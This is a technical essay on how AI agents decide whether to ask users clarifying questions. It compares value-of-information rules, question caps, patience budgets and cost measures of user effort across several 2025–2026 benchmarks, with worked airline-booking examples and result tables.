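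Dong and colleagues also describe one game and one diagnosis, both with questions priced at 0.05. In the animal game, the estimated value of a question fell from 0.26 to 0.05 by the eighth question, and the agent stopped and correctly guessed an alpaca with only 55% confidence. A rule requiring 90% confidence would have continued until the seventeenth question. In the diagnosis, the confidence rule would have stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease. The value-of-information agent estimated the value of a question at 0.70 at that point, continued to a thirteenth, and changed its diagnosis from irritable bowel syndrome to constipation. Dong and colleagues chose these two examples to illustrate the idea.

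### Where the numbers come from

The rule depends on accurate probabilities, so an overconfident agent can follow it correctly and still ask too few questions. Suppose the airline's agent is right about the date 70% of the time but estimates that it is right 95% of the time. It will value the question at 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 instead of 0.30 × 15 = 4.5, and at a price of 1 it will book without asking.

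Dong and colleagues checked calibration, which means whether events to which the model assigns an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Both models were reasonably well calibrated on animals and less so on diagnoses, where calibration matters more because the reward multiplies any error in the probabilities by ten. They checked only the model's top candidate because they had no true distribution to compare against, but the rule also uses the probabilities of the other candidates and the model's predictions of how the user would answer.

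Longer tasks may be harder still. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that classical methods for planning under uncertainty assume an explicit model of the environment, which language-model agents generally lack. In their experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a run.

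Dong and colleagues treat cost more crudely, assigning the same cost c to every question, so T questions cost T × c, whether each takes one word to answer or a search through old receipts. They call this a reasonable first approximation and note that the rule could use a more realistic cost. But changing the value of c would not be enough if the cost rose with each question. If each question makes the user less attentive to the next, asking now also reduces the value of asking later, and an agent that looks only one question ahead will not count that.

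An agent that looks only one question ahead can also ask too little. Two questions may be useful together even if neither is useful alone. Suppose the traveller should switch airlines only if her ticket is refundable and she has no loyalty points to lose. Learning just one of these facts might not change the booking, so the agent would ask about neither.

### Acting first and letting the user correct

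Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a similar agent, called REVOIR, and added an option that Dong and colleagues left out: the agent can act first and let the user correct it. The value of acting first is then

value of the first attempt + P(correction) × (value of the second attempt − cost of the correction).

Suppose the traveller can fix a wrong booking at a total loss of 2, including the fee and the nuisance. Booking without asking then yields an expected 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, while asking first, at a cost of 1, yields 9. So the agent should book Thursday and let her correct it if it's wrong, even though the question was clearly worth asking when a mistake couldn't be undone. This assumes she would notice a mistake in time to fix it.

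REVOIR also prices questions by length. The user sets a number of words she is willing to read in a message from the agent, B_agent, and a number she is willing to write in reply, B_user. Anything within those limits is free. Beyond them, the cost of an exchange is

C = max(0, words read − B_agent) / B_agent + max(0, words written − B_user) / B_user.

With limits of 100 words for a question and 50 for its answer, a 150-word question that takes 60 words to answer costs 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, on a scale where a perfect answer to the user's request is worth 1. A 20-word question with a five-word reply costs nothing. This method accounts for reading and typing, which a flat price ignores, but not for the interruption itself. Several short questions in a row can be free, though a separate limit allows at most ten questions per task.

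The first test used ambiguous factual questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", a film with several versions. A language model played a user with a particular version in mind and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran a second version of REVOIR to compare decision value with information gain. This version was designed to reduce uncertainty instead of improving the answer, with the same penalty for words. The figures below are for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the agent's first answer was final.

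| Free words per message (agent / user) | Decision value: questions | Decision value: correctness | Information gain: questions | Information gain: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| 200 / 100 | 3.95 | 0.544 | 5.32 | 0.540 |
| 300 / 150 | 5.18 | 0.550 | 8.18 | 0.529 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 0.553 | 9.06 | 0.536 |

Answering without asking any questions scored 0.495. The version that sought information asked more questions as the limits rose, with little benefit. The two versions differed in correctness by at most 0.028 across the seven limits tested, so the main benefit of using decision value is asking fewer questions. REVOIR was also not far ahead of simpler methods on this model. An ordinary prompted agent scored 0.541 with 3.80 questions, and one that drafted 20 responses at every turn and took a vote scored 0.564, using more than three times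 as much text as REVOIR did at its highest.

When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, as it should. At six of the seven limits, its questions and the user's corrections together were fewer than its questions alone when the user couldn't make corrections. At the tightest limit, the total rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24. The other methods didn't cut back in this way. The information-gain version reached the highest correctness in this setting (0.577, compared with 0.569 for REVOIR), but it took 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with REVOIR's 3.6.

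The second test involved cooking tasks in a simulated household, where each user had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of some users, REVOIR satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR even scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked.

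The result is stronger evidence about picking useful questions than about weighing their burden, because the price was only 0.0005 per question. At that price, a question is worth asking if it raises the expected share of satisfied preferences by 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR also kept an explicit record of its beliefs about each preference, which may explain part of its lead.

Extra reasoning did not substitute for the calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini decide when to ask, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. It seems to have spent the extra effort composing its answer rather than checking whether it had understood the request.

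When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the film instead of asking which one the user meant. With at least some reasoning effort, direct answers like this scored higher than any method that asked questions. The judge didn't deduct points for length, so the scores didn't reflect the user's effort in finding the relevant line. An evaluation that deducts points for questions but not for long answers would encourage more answers like this.

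Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a simulated user who declined to answer one question in five, with replies like "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still gave more correct answers than any other method when the first answer was final.

In both tests, a simulated user answered the agent's questions. Nine people read some of the logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but on only 8 of the 18 answers it had rejected. If the simulated user complains too readily, acting first looks worse than it is, so with real users an agent should perhaps ask even less often than REVOIR did.

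## Capping the number of questions

An agent can weigh the benefit of a question against the penalty for asking it only if someone sets that penalty, and few evaluators have a good estimate of how large it should be. Many instead set a question budget, which caps the number of questions or the amount of interaction the agent may use in a task. The agent can ask without penalty until it reaches the cap, after which it can't ask any more.

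Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, write this as an optimization problem. If the agent's action at step t costs c(a_t) and the budget is B, the best agent maximizes

P(final answer is correct), subject to Σ_t c(a_t) ≤ B.

Questions use up the budget but don't lower the score, so an agent that solves a problem with 3 units of a 20-unit budget scores the same as one that uses all 20. The agent still has a reason to choose its questions well, since a wasted question may leave too little budget for a useful one. But it has no reason to leave any of the budget unused, however little another answer would add.

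In one of Yue and colleagues' tests, a model reads a short, puzzling story and has to work out the hidden explanation. It has 20 rounds, and in each it can ask a yes/no question or submit an answer. None of the six models solved any of the 46 puzzles without asking questions. With the 20 rounds, the best model, Gemini-3-flash, solved 30.4%. The researchers report the average number of rounds separately, from 12.3 for Kimi-k2 to 18.0 for DeepSeek-v3.2. These averages cover only the puzzles each model solved, so a model doesn't look less efficient if it spends 20 rounds on a puzzle and fails.

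In another test, the model builds a web page from an incomplete description and must ask a yes/no question in each of 20 rounds, even if it has nothing left to ask. Compared with a single round, 20 rounds raised Grok-4.1-fast's score from 53.19 to 57.12, but Kimi-k2's only from 48.88 to 49.03. A price of 0.01 points per question would have cancelled Kimi-k2's gain.

A cap can also hold back a well-calibrated agent without restraining a timid one. Suppose the airline's agent may ask two questions per booking. One traveller has a basic economy ticket and a request so vague that the agent needs three answers to get it right. Another has a business-class ticket and a clear request. A timid agent asks each traveller two questions and isn't penalized for the two unnecessary ones. A well-calibrated agent would ask the first traveller three questions and the second none, which is less work for the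 travellers overall, but the cap stops it from asking the third question it needs for the first booking.

### One budget for many tasks

If many tasks share one budget of questions, each question the agent asks about one booking leaves one fewer for the others. Suppose the agent has four bookings to change, and the first and second questions about each have the following values.

| Booking | First question | Second question |
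|---|---|---|
| Basic economy, date unclear | 4.50 | 1.20 |
| Basic economy, destination airport unclear | 3.00 | 0.80 |
| Business class, date unclear | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Business class, seat unclear | 0.30 | 0.05 |

With a cap of one question per booking, the agent asks one question about each booking, for a total value of 8.25. If it can instead divide four questions among all the bookings, it asks two about each basic economy ticket and none about the business-class tickets, for a total of 9.50.

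The pool gives questions an implicit price, which economists call a shadow price. The agent asks the question worth 0.80 and skips the one worth 0.45, as it would if every question cost 0.60. The shadow price depends on how scarce questions are, not on how much they burden anyone. If the pool shrank to two questions, it would rise to somewhere between 1.20 and 3.00, although questions would be no more work to answer. On a quiet day with only the two business-class bookings, the agent would ask all four of the questions about them, including the one worth 0.05, because unused questions still have no value.

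This example is easy for the agent because it knows every booking and every value in advance. If requests arrive one at a time, it has to guess how many questions to save for later. The score also has to reflect how much each booking matters. If every correct booking earned one point, the agent would use its questions wherever they prevented the most errors, even if those errors were minor. Pooling also makes the evaluation harder to run, because the result on one task depends on which tasks came before it.

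Still, a pool is closer to real life than a cap per task, because a person who uses several agents has to divide their attention among them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. Each agent has a task with a missing requirement. It can search existing records for the answer, do work that doesn't depend on it, or submit a question and keep working while it waits. If the search succeeds first, the agent withdraws its question. A central controller decides which questions to submit and which one the person answers next, so one agent's question can keep the others waiting.

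Some designs combine a budget with a price. In *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance* (2026), several agents share a budget, and the system considers only questions that fit within what remains. It asks the best of these only if the estimated benefit is greater than the estimated cost, so it can finish with some of the budget unspent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also combine their price for long messages with a cap. At the loosest word limit, the cap probably ended many of the conversations in which their agent sought information.

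### Planted ambiguities in BIRD-Interact

BIRD-Interact, a test of database assistants, adjusts the budget to each task. The agent has to turn a request in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIRD-INTERACT*, started with clear requests and had trained annotators make them ambiguous. An annotator might write "elderly people" without giving an age, leave out how many decimal places the user wants, or delete the definition of a technical term from the documentation. For each ambiguity, they recorded the answer, which a simulated user can give if the agent asks. The full set has 600 tasks with an average of 3.9 ambiguities each. Each task also has a follow-up request, which the agent sees only if it gets the first part right.

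In the conversational mode, the agent receives the database's structure and documentation at the start. The number of questions it may ask is

m + λ,

where m is the number of planted ambiguities and λ is the user's patience, which Huo and colleagues set to 3 by default. In the agentic mode, the agent has to look things up for itself, and each action uses part of a total budget of

B = 6 + 2m + 2λ.

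Asking a question uses 2 units, submitting an answer uses 3, running a query uses 1, and looking something up uses 0.5 or 1. A task with four ambiguities allows seven questions in the conversational mode and 6 + 8 + 6 = 20 units in the agentic mode. Asking about each ambiguity once uses 8 units, and submitting a correct answer to each of the two parts uses another 6, which leaves 6 for exploring the database.

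Within a single task, the agentic budget makes the agent trade questions against other actions, because one question uses as many units as two database queries. This gives the agent a reason to check the documentation before asking the user. Leftover units still have no value.

Both formulas depend on m, which the designers know only because they planted the ambiguities. A real user doesn't know how many details her request leaves open, and her patience doesn't grow by one question for each detail she leaves out. The budget can also reveal m to the agent, which learns its total budget B at the start. With the default patience, m = (B − 12)/2, so an agent that had learned the formula in training could tell from a budget of 20 that there were four things to ask about.

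Neither formula takes the stakes into account. An ambiguity about decimal places adds as much to the budget as one about which patients need urgent care.

Huo and colleagues tested seven models in 2025, all of them now old. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each model got the first part right and the percentage on which it got both right.

| Model | Conversational: first part | Conversational: both parts | Agentic: first part | Agentic: both parts |
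|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.50 | 8.67 | 29.17 | 17.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.33 | 14.17 | 27.83 | 12.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.00 | 8.33 | 21.00 | 9.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.00 | 16.33 | 20.33 | 10.33 |
| o3-mini | 24.00 | 15.83 | 19.83 | 8.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.50 | 8.50 | 17.17 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22.00 | 10.83 | 13.33 | 4.17 |

On the first part, GPT-5 was the worst of the seven models in the conversational mode and the best in the agentic mode. To find out why it did badly in the conversational mode, Huo and colleagues gave it the clarification dialogues that two other models had held with the simulated user, and had it write only the final query. Its success rate rose significantly, so the problem was probably its questions and not its SQL. The budget may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the two modes also differ in what the agent knows at the start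 and how it can test its answers. Still, an evaluator who had run only one mode would have been wrong about how GPT-5 ranked in the other.

On a smaller set of 300 tasks, Huo and colleagues capped questions with patience settings of 0, 3, 5 and 7. Several models improved as the cap rose, Claude Sonnet 3.7 most clearly. This is expected when the score doesn't penalize extra questions, and it is weak evidence of how many questions a user should have to answer.

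The agents' main problem was asking too few questions, which a cap can't correct. In a sample of 50 failed runs, more than 80% of the errors came from ambiguities the agent had not fully resolved. Agents asked about one question per task, although the average task had about four ambiguities. But spending more of the budget on the user did not guarantee success. In the agentic mode, o3-mini spent 91% of its budget on questions and submissions and got the first part right less than a fifth of the time, while GPT-5 divided its budget about evenly between the user and the database.

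To simulate the user, a language model first classifies each question as being about a planted ambiguity, about some other detail of the correct query, or as one the user shouldn't answer, such as a request for the solution. It then writes a reply that fits the category. A simulator that gives away the solution makes questions look more valuable than they are. Simpler simulators gave improper replies to as many as 67.4% of the questions they should have refused, compared with as few as 2.7% for this design.

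Huo and colleagues also had human experts play the user for all seven models on 100 tasks. The models' success rates with the experts correlated at 0.84 with their success rates with the two-step simulator, and at 0.61 with those from a simpler simulator built on the same language model. Each correlation is based on only seven models, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't test whether people would put up with as many questions as the simulator does.

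### A user who runs out of patience

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, September 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark in which the user's patience can run out before the agent has finished. It adapts tasks from WebShop, an online-shopping test, and from the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench. In her first message, the user omits, misstates or obscures part of what she wants, and she may later change her mind without saying so.

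In the standard setting, the user starts with 10 units of patience. A question uses up 2 units, a rejected proposal 4, and a garbled message 1, while exploring the shop or the database uses none. The agent can ask five questions, or make two wrong proposals and ask one question. If it asks a question when the user has fewer than 2 units left, it gets no answer and has to submit its best guess. Other simulated users start with between 7 and 12 units, and one type refuses to answer half of the questions it could answer.

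If the agent's best guess has a probability e of being wrong, proposing it now uses 4e units of patience on average, while a question certain to reveal the right answer uses 2. Asking first therefore saves patience only when the guess is more likely to be wrong than right. Zhang and colleagues chose the two-to-one ratio to discourage hasty proposals, so it doesn't measure whether people mind wrong proposals more than questions.

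They compared an agent that never asks with seven published methods for asking questions and three of their own. The table shows five of the eleven, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Method | WebShop success (%) | Patience left on WebShop | Retail success (%) | Airline success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5 | 4.49 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Just Ask | 54.8 | 2.35 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| SAGE | 54.8 | 1.78 | 69.7 | 58.2 |
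| CTA | 53.2 | 1.50 | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | 58.0 | 2.36 | 71.4 | 59.5 |

The agent that never asked questions still used more than half of the user's patience on WebShop, almost certainly through rejected proposals. An evaluation that counted only questions would have recorded no burden on the user.

Just Ask and SAGE succeeded equally often on WebShop, but SAGE left the user with less patience. A deduction for each question or rejected proposal would favor Just Ask. CTA used the most patience of the five and did barely better than never asking. Zhang and colleagues report remaining patience separately from success, which at least makes such differences visible.

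Asking helped much more on the retail and airline tasks, where the agent changes records, than on WebShop. Zhang and colleagues infer that clarification is more valuable when misunderstandings have more serious consequences. They may be right, but this result is weak evidence for it, because the tasks differ in many other ways and every failure lowers the success score equally.

In this benchmark, a question can also change what the user wants. If it touches on something she might reconsider, she switches to a different preference with a probability of 10% to 80%, depending on the type of user. Real users probably change their minds this way too, and neither a cap nor a fixed price accounts for it.

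### When more questions do harm

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that raising the cap on questions sometimes lowers an agent's success rate, even though in theory questions that carry no penalty can't do harm. The study added a second model, called a clarifier, to agents on τ-bench. After each tool call, the clarifier decides whether to ask the simulated user a question.

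They then varied the maximum number of clarifications. The average success rate on the retail and airline tasks rose from about 15% with no clarification to over 21% at a moderate budget, then levelled off or fell. The total number of steps per task was 24.2 with no clarification, 22.1 with a budget of two, 26.5 with six and 23.6 with 16. Between budgets of six and 16, steps fell while success improved, so the questions apparently saved the agent some useless actions. Beyond 16, the number of steps rose to 25.1 and success did not improve.

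Deng and colleagues attribute the decline to too many questions filling the conversation with distracting material. This is plausible, but the decline was clearest on the airline tasks, of which there are only 50. Each is worth one percentage point in the two-part average, so a few unlucky failures could produce a small drop. The main experiments also used a weak agent, Qwen3-8B, and a stronger one might cope better with a long conversation.

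The same study shows that an agent can learn to ask less without a cap. Deng and colleagues trained a small clarifier with a reward based on how much an exchange helps a model predict the user's true goal G:

R = (1/L) × [log P(G | conversation, question, answer) − log P(G | conversation)],

where L is the length of G in tokens. Not asking earns zero, and an exchange that makes the goal harder to predict earns less than zero. In one example, a customer wants to exchange some sneakers. Asking how she wants to pay earned 0.65, because her reply included the number of a gift card that the agent needed. Asking her to confirm that she still wanted the exchange earned −0.05.

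After training, the clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2, and the success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. With no clarifier, the success rate was 15.4%. The budget experiment reached a higher success rate, but it used a different sampling method, so the two results aren't directly comparable. If they were, the larger budget would rank higher on success rate alone, and the trained clarifier would rank higher if the price per question were high enough.

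In the sneaker example, the reward is slightly lower for requesting confirmation than for staying silent, although τ-bench's rules require the request before such an exchange. The main agent can still ask for confirmation itself, but anyone who trained a whole agent this way would need to exempt required questions. A cap needs the same exemption, or an agent that has used up its questions will have to break the rules or abandon the task.

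### Telling the agent its budget

In BIRD-Interact's agentic mode, the agent sees how much patience remains after every action, such as "7/10". *Learning to Retrieve* (2026), a later study of database agents, adapts the same prompt and also states the total budget at the start. In Drift-Bench++, whether the agent sees the number depends on the method under test. *BAP-SQL* (2026) shows the agent an estimate of what a query will use up and has a separate program enforce the limit, but it does this for budgets on queries and text, not on questions to a user.

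An agent that is told its limit can plan. With two questions left, it can save one for the final booking, whereas an agent that isn't told may use both on seats and then have to guess the date. A hidden cap therefore partly tests luck. But real users rarely say how many more questions they will answer, so an agent that does well with a stated limit may not do well without that information. An agent told that it has seven questions might also take seven to be a normal number to ask.

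The wording around a cap may matter as much as the cap. BIRD-Interact's prompt tells the agent to conserve the user's patience. It also warns twice, in capital letters, that failing to find out what the user wants will cause a million-dollar loss and get the agent fired. Agents still asked only about one question per task. It is hard to say whether mentioning patience lowered that number or mentioning the loss raised it.

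Whether to show the agent the limit depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know how well an agent uses a limited number of questions should show it the limit, as a user would by writing "ask me two things at most". To find out whether the agent asks too much when it isn't given a limit, she should hide the limit, set it high enough that few runs reach it, and record how many questions the agent asks. Huo and colleagues plan to run BIRD-Interact without any budget, which would show how agents behave when they aren't told that the user's patience is limited.

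## Measuring the effort a question demands

A question budget treats every question alike. Suppose three airline agents each ask the traveller one thing:

- "Thursday evening or Friday morning?"
- "What is the confirmation code for your Thursday hotel?"
- "Which name is the booking under?"

Suppose an agent asks a user three questions, each under ten words long. She can answer the first from memory, but has to find an old email to answer the second. The third is easy but probably the most annoying, because the agent could find the answer in the booking it already has open. Counting questions assigns the same burden to all three, and counting words would barely separate them.

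*The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, a study from the 1990s, defined the performance of two cooperating agents as the quality of their solution minus their collaborative effort. It weighted messages, inferences and retrievals from memory separately, because a simple sum would assume that each takes the same effort. The log of an AI agent's evaluation records the messages, but not the traveller's inferences or her search for the email. Evaluators therefore estimate effort from the number of turns, the amount the user has to read or write, the time she takes, or a rating of how demanding the question is.

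### Turns, words and time

*Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a user's effort by the number of rounds she leads plus the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) she has to process. Its experiment counted only the rounds, with GPT-4o playing a user who wanted a travel plan. The plans improved at first and levelled off after about five rounds. In the simpler of two set-ups, with GPT-4o also as the agent, the user's effort did not improve the result. The final plan scored 0.479, compared with 0.518 when the agent worked alone.

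A second analysis measured effort by the number of tokens the simulated user wrote. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 often needed more text from the user without producing better plans. Neither analysis counted the text the user had to read, which would have been the best sign of how hard a long itinerary was to check.

Shen and colleagues also object to treating the user's effort only as something to minimise. A person who explores a dataset or plans a holiday may find out what she wants by taking part. They therefore plot the quality of the result against her effort instead of rewarding the agent that involves her least. The title of the version published in 2026, *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*, reflects this aim. The objection is weaker for a flight change, where the traveller learns little from the agent's questions.

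Counting questions also misses the work of a user whose agent should have asked and didn't. *π-Bench* (2026) gives a simulated user a set of needs that her request doesn't mention, and scores

proactivity = (needs the agent met unprompted + needs it asked about) / all hidden needs.

In π-Bench, the user has to raise any needs that the agent neither asks about nor works out itself. Working for a simulated researcher, GPT-5.4 satisfied 66% of the checklist for the finished work but scored only 46% on proactivity, so the user had to volunteer more than half of what she wanted. However, the benchmark gives the agent the same credit for asking about a need as for working it out without asking, so it doesn't penalize questions.

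*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both turns and tokens. It tested agents that research a topic on the web and write a long report. The researchers took 100 detailed requests, each with an existing report, and shortened the requests to leave more open. A language model played the user, using the existing report as a guide to what the user wanted. An agent could ask for clarification once while planning, three times during the research and once before writing. The score averaged five measures of how closely the new report matched the existing one.

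The table shows roughly how much the user read and wrote per report, calculated as the number of turns times the tokens per turn. The token figures come only from the English half of the tasks.

| Model | Turns | Tokens read | Tokens written | Gain in score from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 1.08 | 160 | 140 | 7.97 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.32 | 340 | 160 | 3.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 510 | 220 | 4.96 |
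| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.70 | 680 | 300 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.10 | 640 | 360 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.41 | 630 | 350 | 6.43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.62 | 650 | 590 | 10.96 |

Grok required the least effort from the user by every measure, but which model required the most depends on the measure. Llama took the most turns and needed almost twice as much writing from the user as DeepSeek, while DeepSeek gave the user slightly more to read. Pricing by turns would therefore charge Llama 70% more than DeepSeek, while pricing by reading would charge it slightly less.

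The average gain was 6.39 points, but in 19.9% of cases the report matched worse after clarification than without it. Measuring only the user's effort would not show that the effort had been counterproductive in those cases.

How much a user writes also depends on whether the user is a person or a simulation. The simulated user's replies averaged over 100 tokens for every model, which is a lot for someone answering a question or two. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes CollabLLM, a project that trained a model to hold longer conversations and measured efficiency with a token count. Real users in CollabLLM's trial wrote shorter and more fragmented sentences than the simulated ones. Feng and colleagues had two people answer the agent's questions on ten tasks. The score was 71.3 without questions, 76.8 when the two people answered and 78.4 when the simulated user answered,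 so the benefit of asking didn't depend on the simulation. They don't report how much the two people wrote.

The research on interruptions showed that time is a poor measure of disruption, and time has another problem as a measure when questions come before an answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half answered two clarifying questions first. Everyone saw three replies, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

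People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the replies than those who had not. They were more satisfied and accepted more replies unchanged, including faulty ones. An evaluation based on time would count this as effort saved by the questions, although some of the time saved probably came from checking less carefully. People were also more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned a subject the assistant had asked about. The replies took account of users' answers, so the questions alone may not explain the whole effect.

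In their four-person test of a questioning assistant, Sankar and colleagues also tracked a physiological indicator of mental load, a ratio of brain-wave frequencies. With the assistant, the ratio fell in all four phases of the work for two people and rose in three phases for a third, with mixed results for the fourth. The results are weak evidence about whether the assistant reduced mental load because so few people took part.

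*COCORELI* (2025) combines several stand-ins for the burden on users: unnecessary questions, questions the system failed to ask, tokens and time. It acknowledges that people may perceive this burden differently. Another approach is to rate how much effort each question demands and check the ratings against human judgments.

### A cost that depends on the question

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, took this approach in October 2026. (They are a different team from the one that built Drift-Bench++.) Every discretionary question costs 1 unit, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable:

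cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10).

A language model judge assigns both ratings. The readability rating r runs from 0 to 20, where 20 is easiest. It depends on whether the agent's need is clear, the message makes a single request, the user can answer without decoding jargon, any requested action is concrete, and the message is concise. The value rating v runs from 0 to 10 and is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user knows it. The judge sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply or the outcome.

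Suppose an airline agent describes two fares with different conditions and asks the traveller which one she wants. The message takes some effort to read, but only she can decide, so it might get a readability of 16 and a value of 9, for a cost of 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. "Which name is the booking under?" might get a readability of 18 and a value of 1, for a cost of 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0. The second question is easier to read, but it costs over 50% more because the agent shouldn't have asked it.

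A message counts as one question even if it asks for several things. More than half of the messages in the experiments did, averaging about two questions each. Bundling can lower the readability rating, but this adds at most 1 to the charge, so asking for four details in one message always incurs a smaller charge than asking for them in four separate messages. Questions that the task's rules require carry no charge.

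Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 382 tasks in four domains: retail, airline and telecom support from τ-bench and its successor, and shopping on WebShop. They ran each task three times. GPT-5.5 played the user, who began with a vague goal and gave details only when the agent asked for them. GPT-5.6 Terra decided which questions were discretionary, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge. People compared 80 held-out pairs of questions for value and another 80 for readability. The judge agreed with them 90% of the time on both, about as often as people agreed with each other.

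### Whether costly questions are more tiring

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the total cost reflects what a conversation demands of a person, since agreement about individual questions doesn't show this. Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations in which the same model had worked on the same task. Without seeing costs or outcomes, they chose the conversation that seemed more tiring overall, then the one with the more burdensome questions.

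In 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions, so counting questions could not rank them. The table shows how often the annotators picked the conversation that each score ranked higher, leaving out ties. Guessing would match the annotators 50% of the time.

| Score used to rank the pair | More tiring overall (%) | More burdensome questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 75.0 | 71.7 |
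| Avoidability alone | 73.6 | 71.1 |
| Reading difficulty alone | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| Number of words in the questions | 56.7 | 49.6 |

The cost assigned to a question captures information that a count of questions misses, and nearly all of that information comes from avoidability. Word count performed about as well as guessing, which is a problem for evaluations that measure effort only in tokens.

This was a less fair test of the other measures, though, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs whose costs differed by at least 0.5 units but whose lengths were similar. The pairs typically differed by 0.70 units in avoidability but only 0.10 in reading difficulty. A two-page question might well tire people, but pairs of similar length could hardly have shown it.

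In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions than the other. Annotators judged its questions more burdensome in 90.8% of answers, but judged the conversation more tiring overall in only 62.5%.

One could object that the avoidability charge counts the same fault twice. Zhang and colleagues combine task reward R, on a scale from 0 to 1, with total cost A as

U = R − λA,

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. A useless question does nothing for R, so the agent already gets no benefit from asking it. Charging extra for its uselessness can then change which questions are worth asking. Suppose λ is 0.03 and a question that mostly repeats what the traveller has said would still raise the expected reward by 0.04. With a readability of 18 and no avoidability charge, it costs 1.1 × 0.03 = 0.033, so the agent should ask. With a value rating of 2, it costs 1.9 × 0.03 = 0.057, so the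 agent should not, even though its small benefit was already in the reward.

The annotators found conversations with avoidable questions more tiring even when the number of questions was the same. They didn't know whether the task had succeeded when they judged this. If a pointless question both fails to help and irritates the person answering it, the score can reasonably reflect both harms.

I think this answers the objection in principle but doesn't justify the size of the charge.

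The annotators' choices support a ranking of conversations, and the maximum charge of 1 unit was set before the study began. There were only two annotators, and they were reading other people's conversations rather than interrupting their own work to answer questions. The instructions for the second judgment, unlike those for the first, told them to consider whether the questions were justified, which helps the cost agree with the annotators.

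Weights of this kind can change the outcome of a comparison. *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026) simulates analysts and AI systems designing charts together, and raising its weight on readability and scale from 0.40 to 0.60 reversed the order of two of the conditions. The main savings in *Ask Less, Ask Better* hardly depend on the surcharges, however, so an evaluator worried about double counting can check the result against a plain count of messages.

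### What caps save and the break-even price

Zhang and colleagues compared agents that could ask unlimited questions, agents limited to one, two or three, and agents that could not ask any. The table gives averages over the eight models and four domains, with reward on a scale of 0 to 100. Some of the figures were calculated from the reported differences.

| Cap on questions | Reward | Cost per task | Cost saved (%) | Gain from asking kept (%) | Break-even price against no cap |
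|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 35.4 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 42.3 | 1.2 | 73 | 49 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 45.4 | 2.1 | 52 | 71 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 46.6 | 2.8 | 36 | 80 | 0.018 |
| No cap | 49.4 | 4.4 | 0 | 100 | – |

The caps keep 86% to 94% of the reward, but an agent that never asks anything keeps 72%. Asking adds 14 points to the reward, and the caps keep only 49% to 80% of that gain.

Whether the saving is worth the loss depends on the price λ, which differs between users and which nobody knows in advance. The break-even price is the λ at which two policies have the same utility. Setting R₁ − λA₁ equal to R₂ − λA₂ gives

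λ* = (R₁ − R₂) / (A₁ − A₂).

Removing a cap of three raises reward by (0.494 − 0.466) / (4.42 − 2.84), or about 0.018, per unit of added cost. The cap is better for users who would give up more reward than that to avoid one unit of cost. Other users should let the agent ask freely.

By the same formula, an agent that never asks does better on average than one with no cap on questions once the price exceeds about 0.032, and better than one limited to a single question once it exceeds about 0.058. A benchmark with a price of 0.10 per unit would therefore reward the average agent here for never asking. GPT-6 Astra asks better questions, and its break-even price for a single question is about 0.12, so it should still ask one at 0.10.

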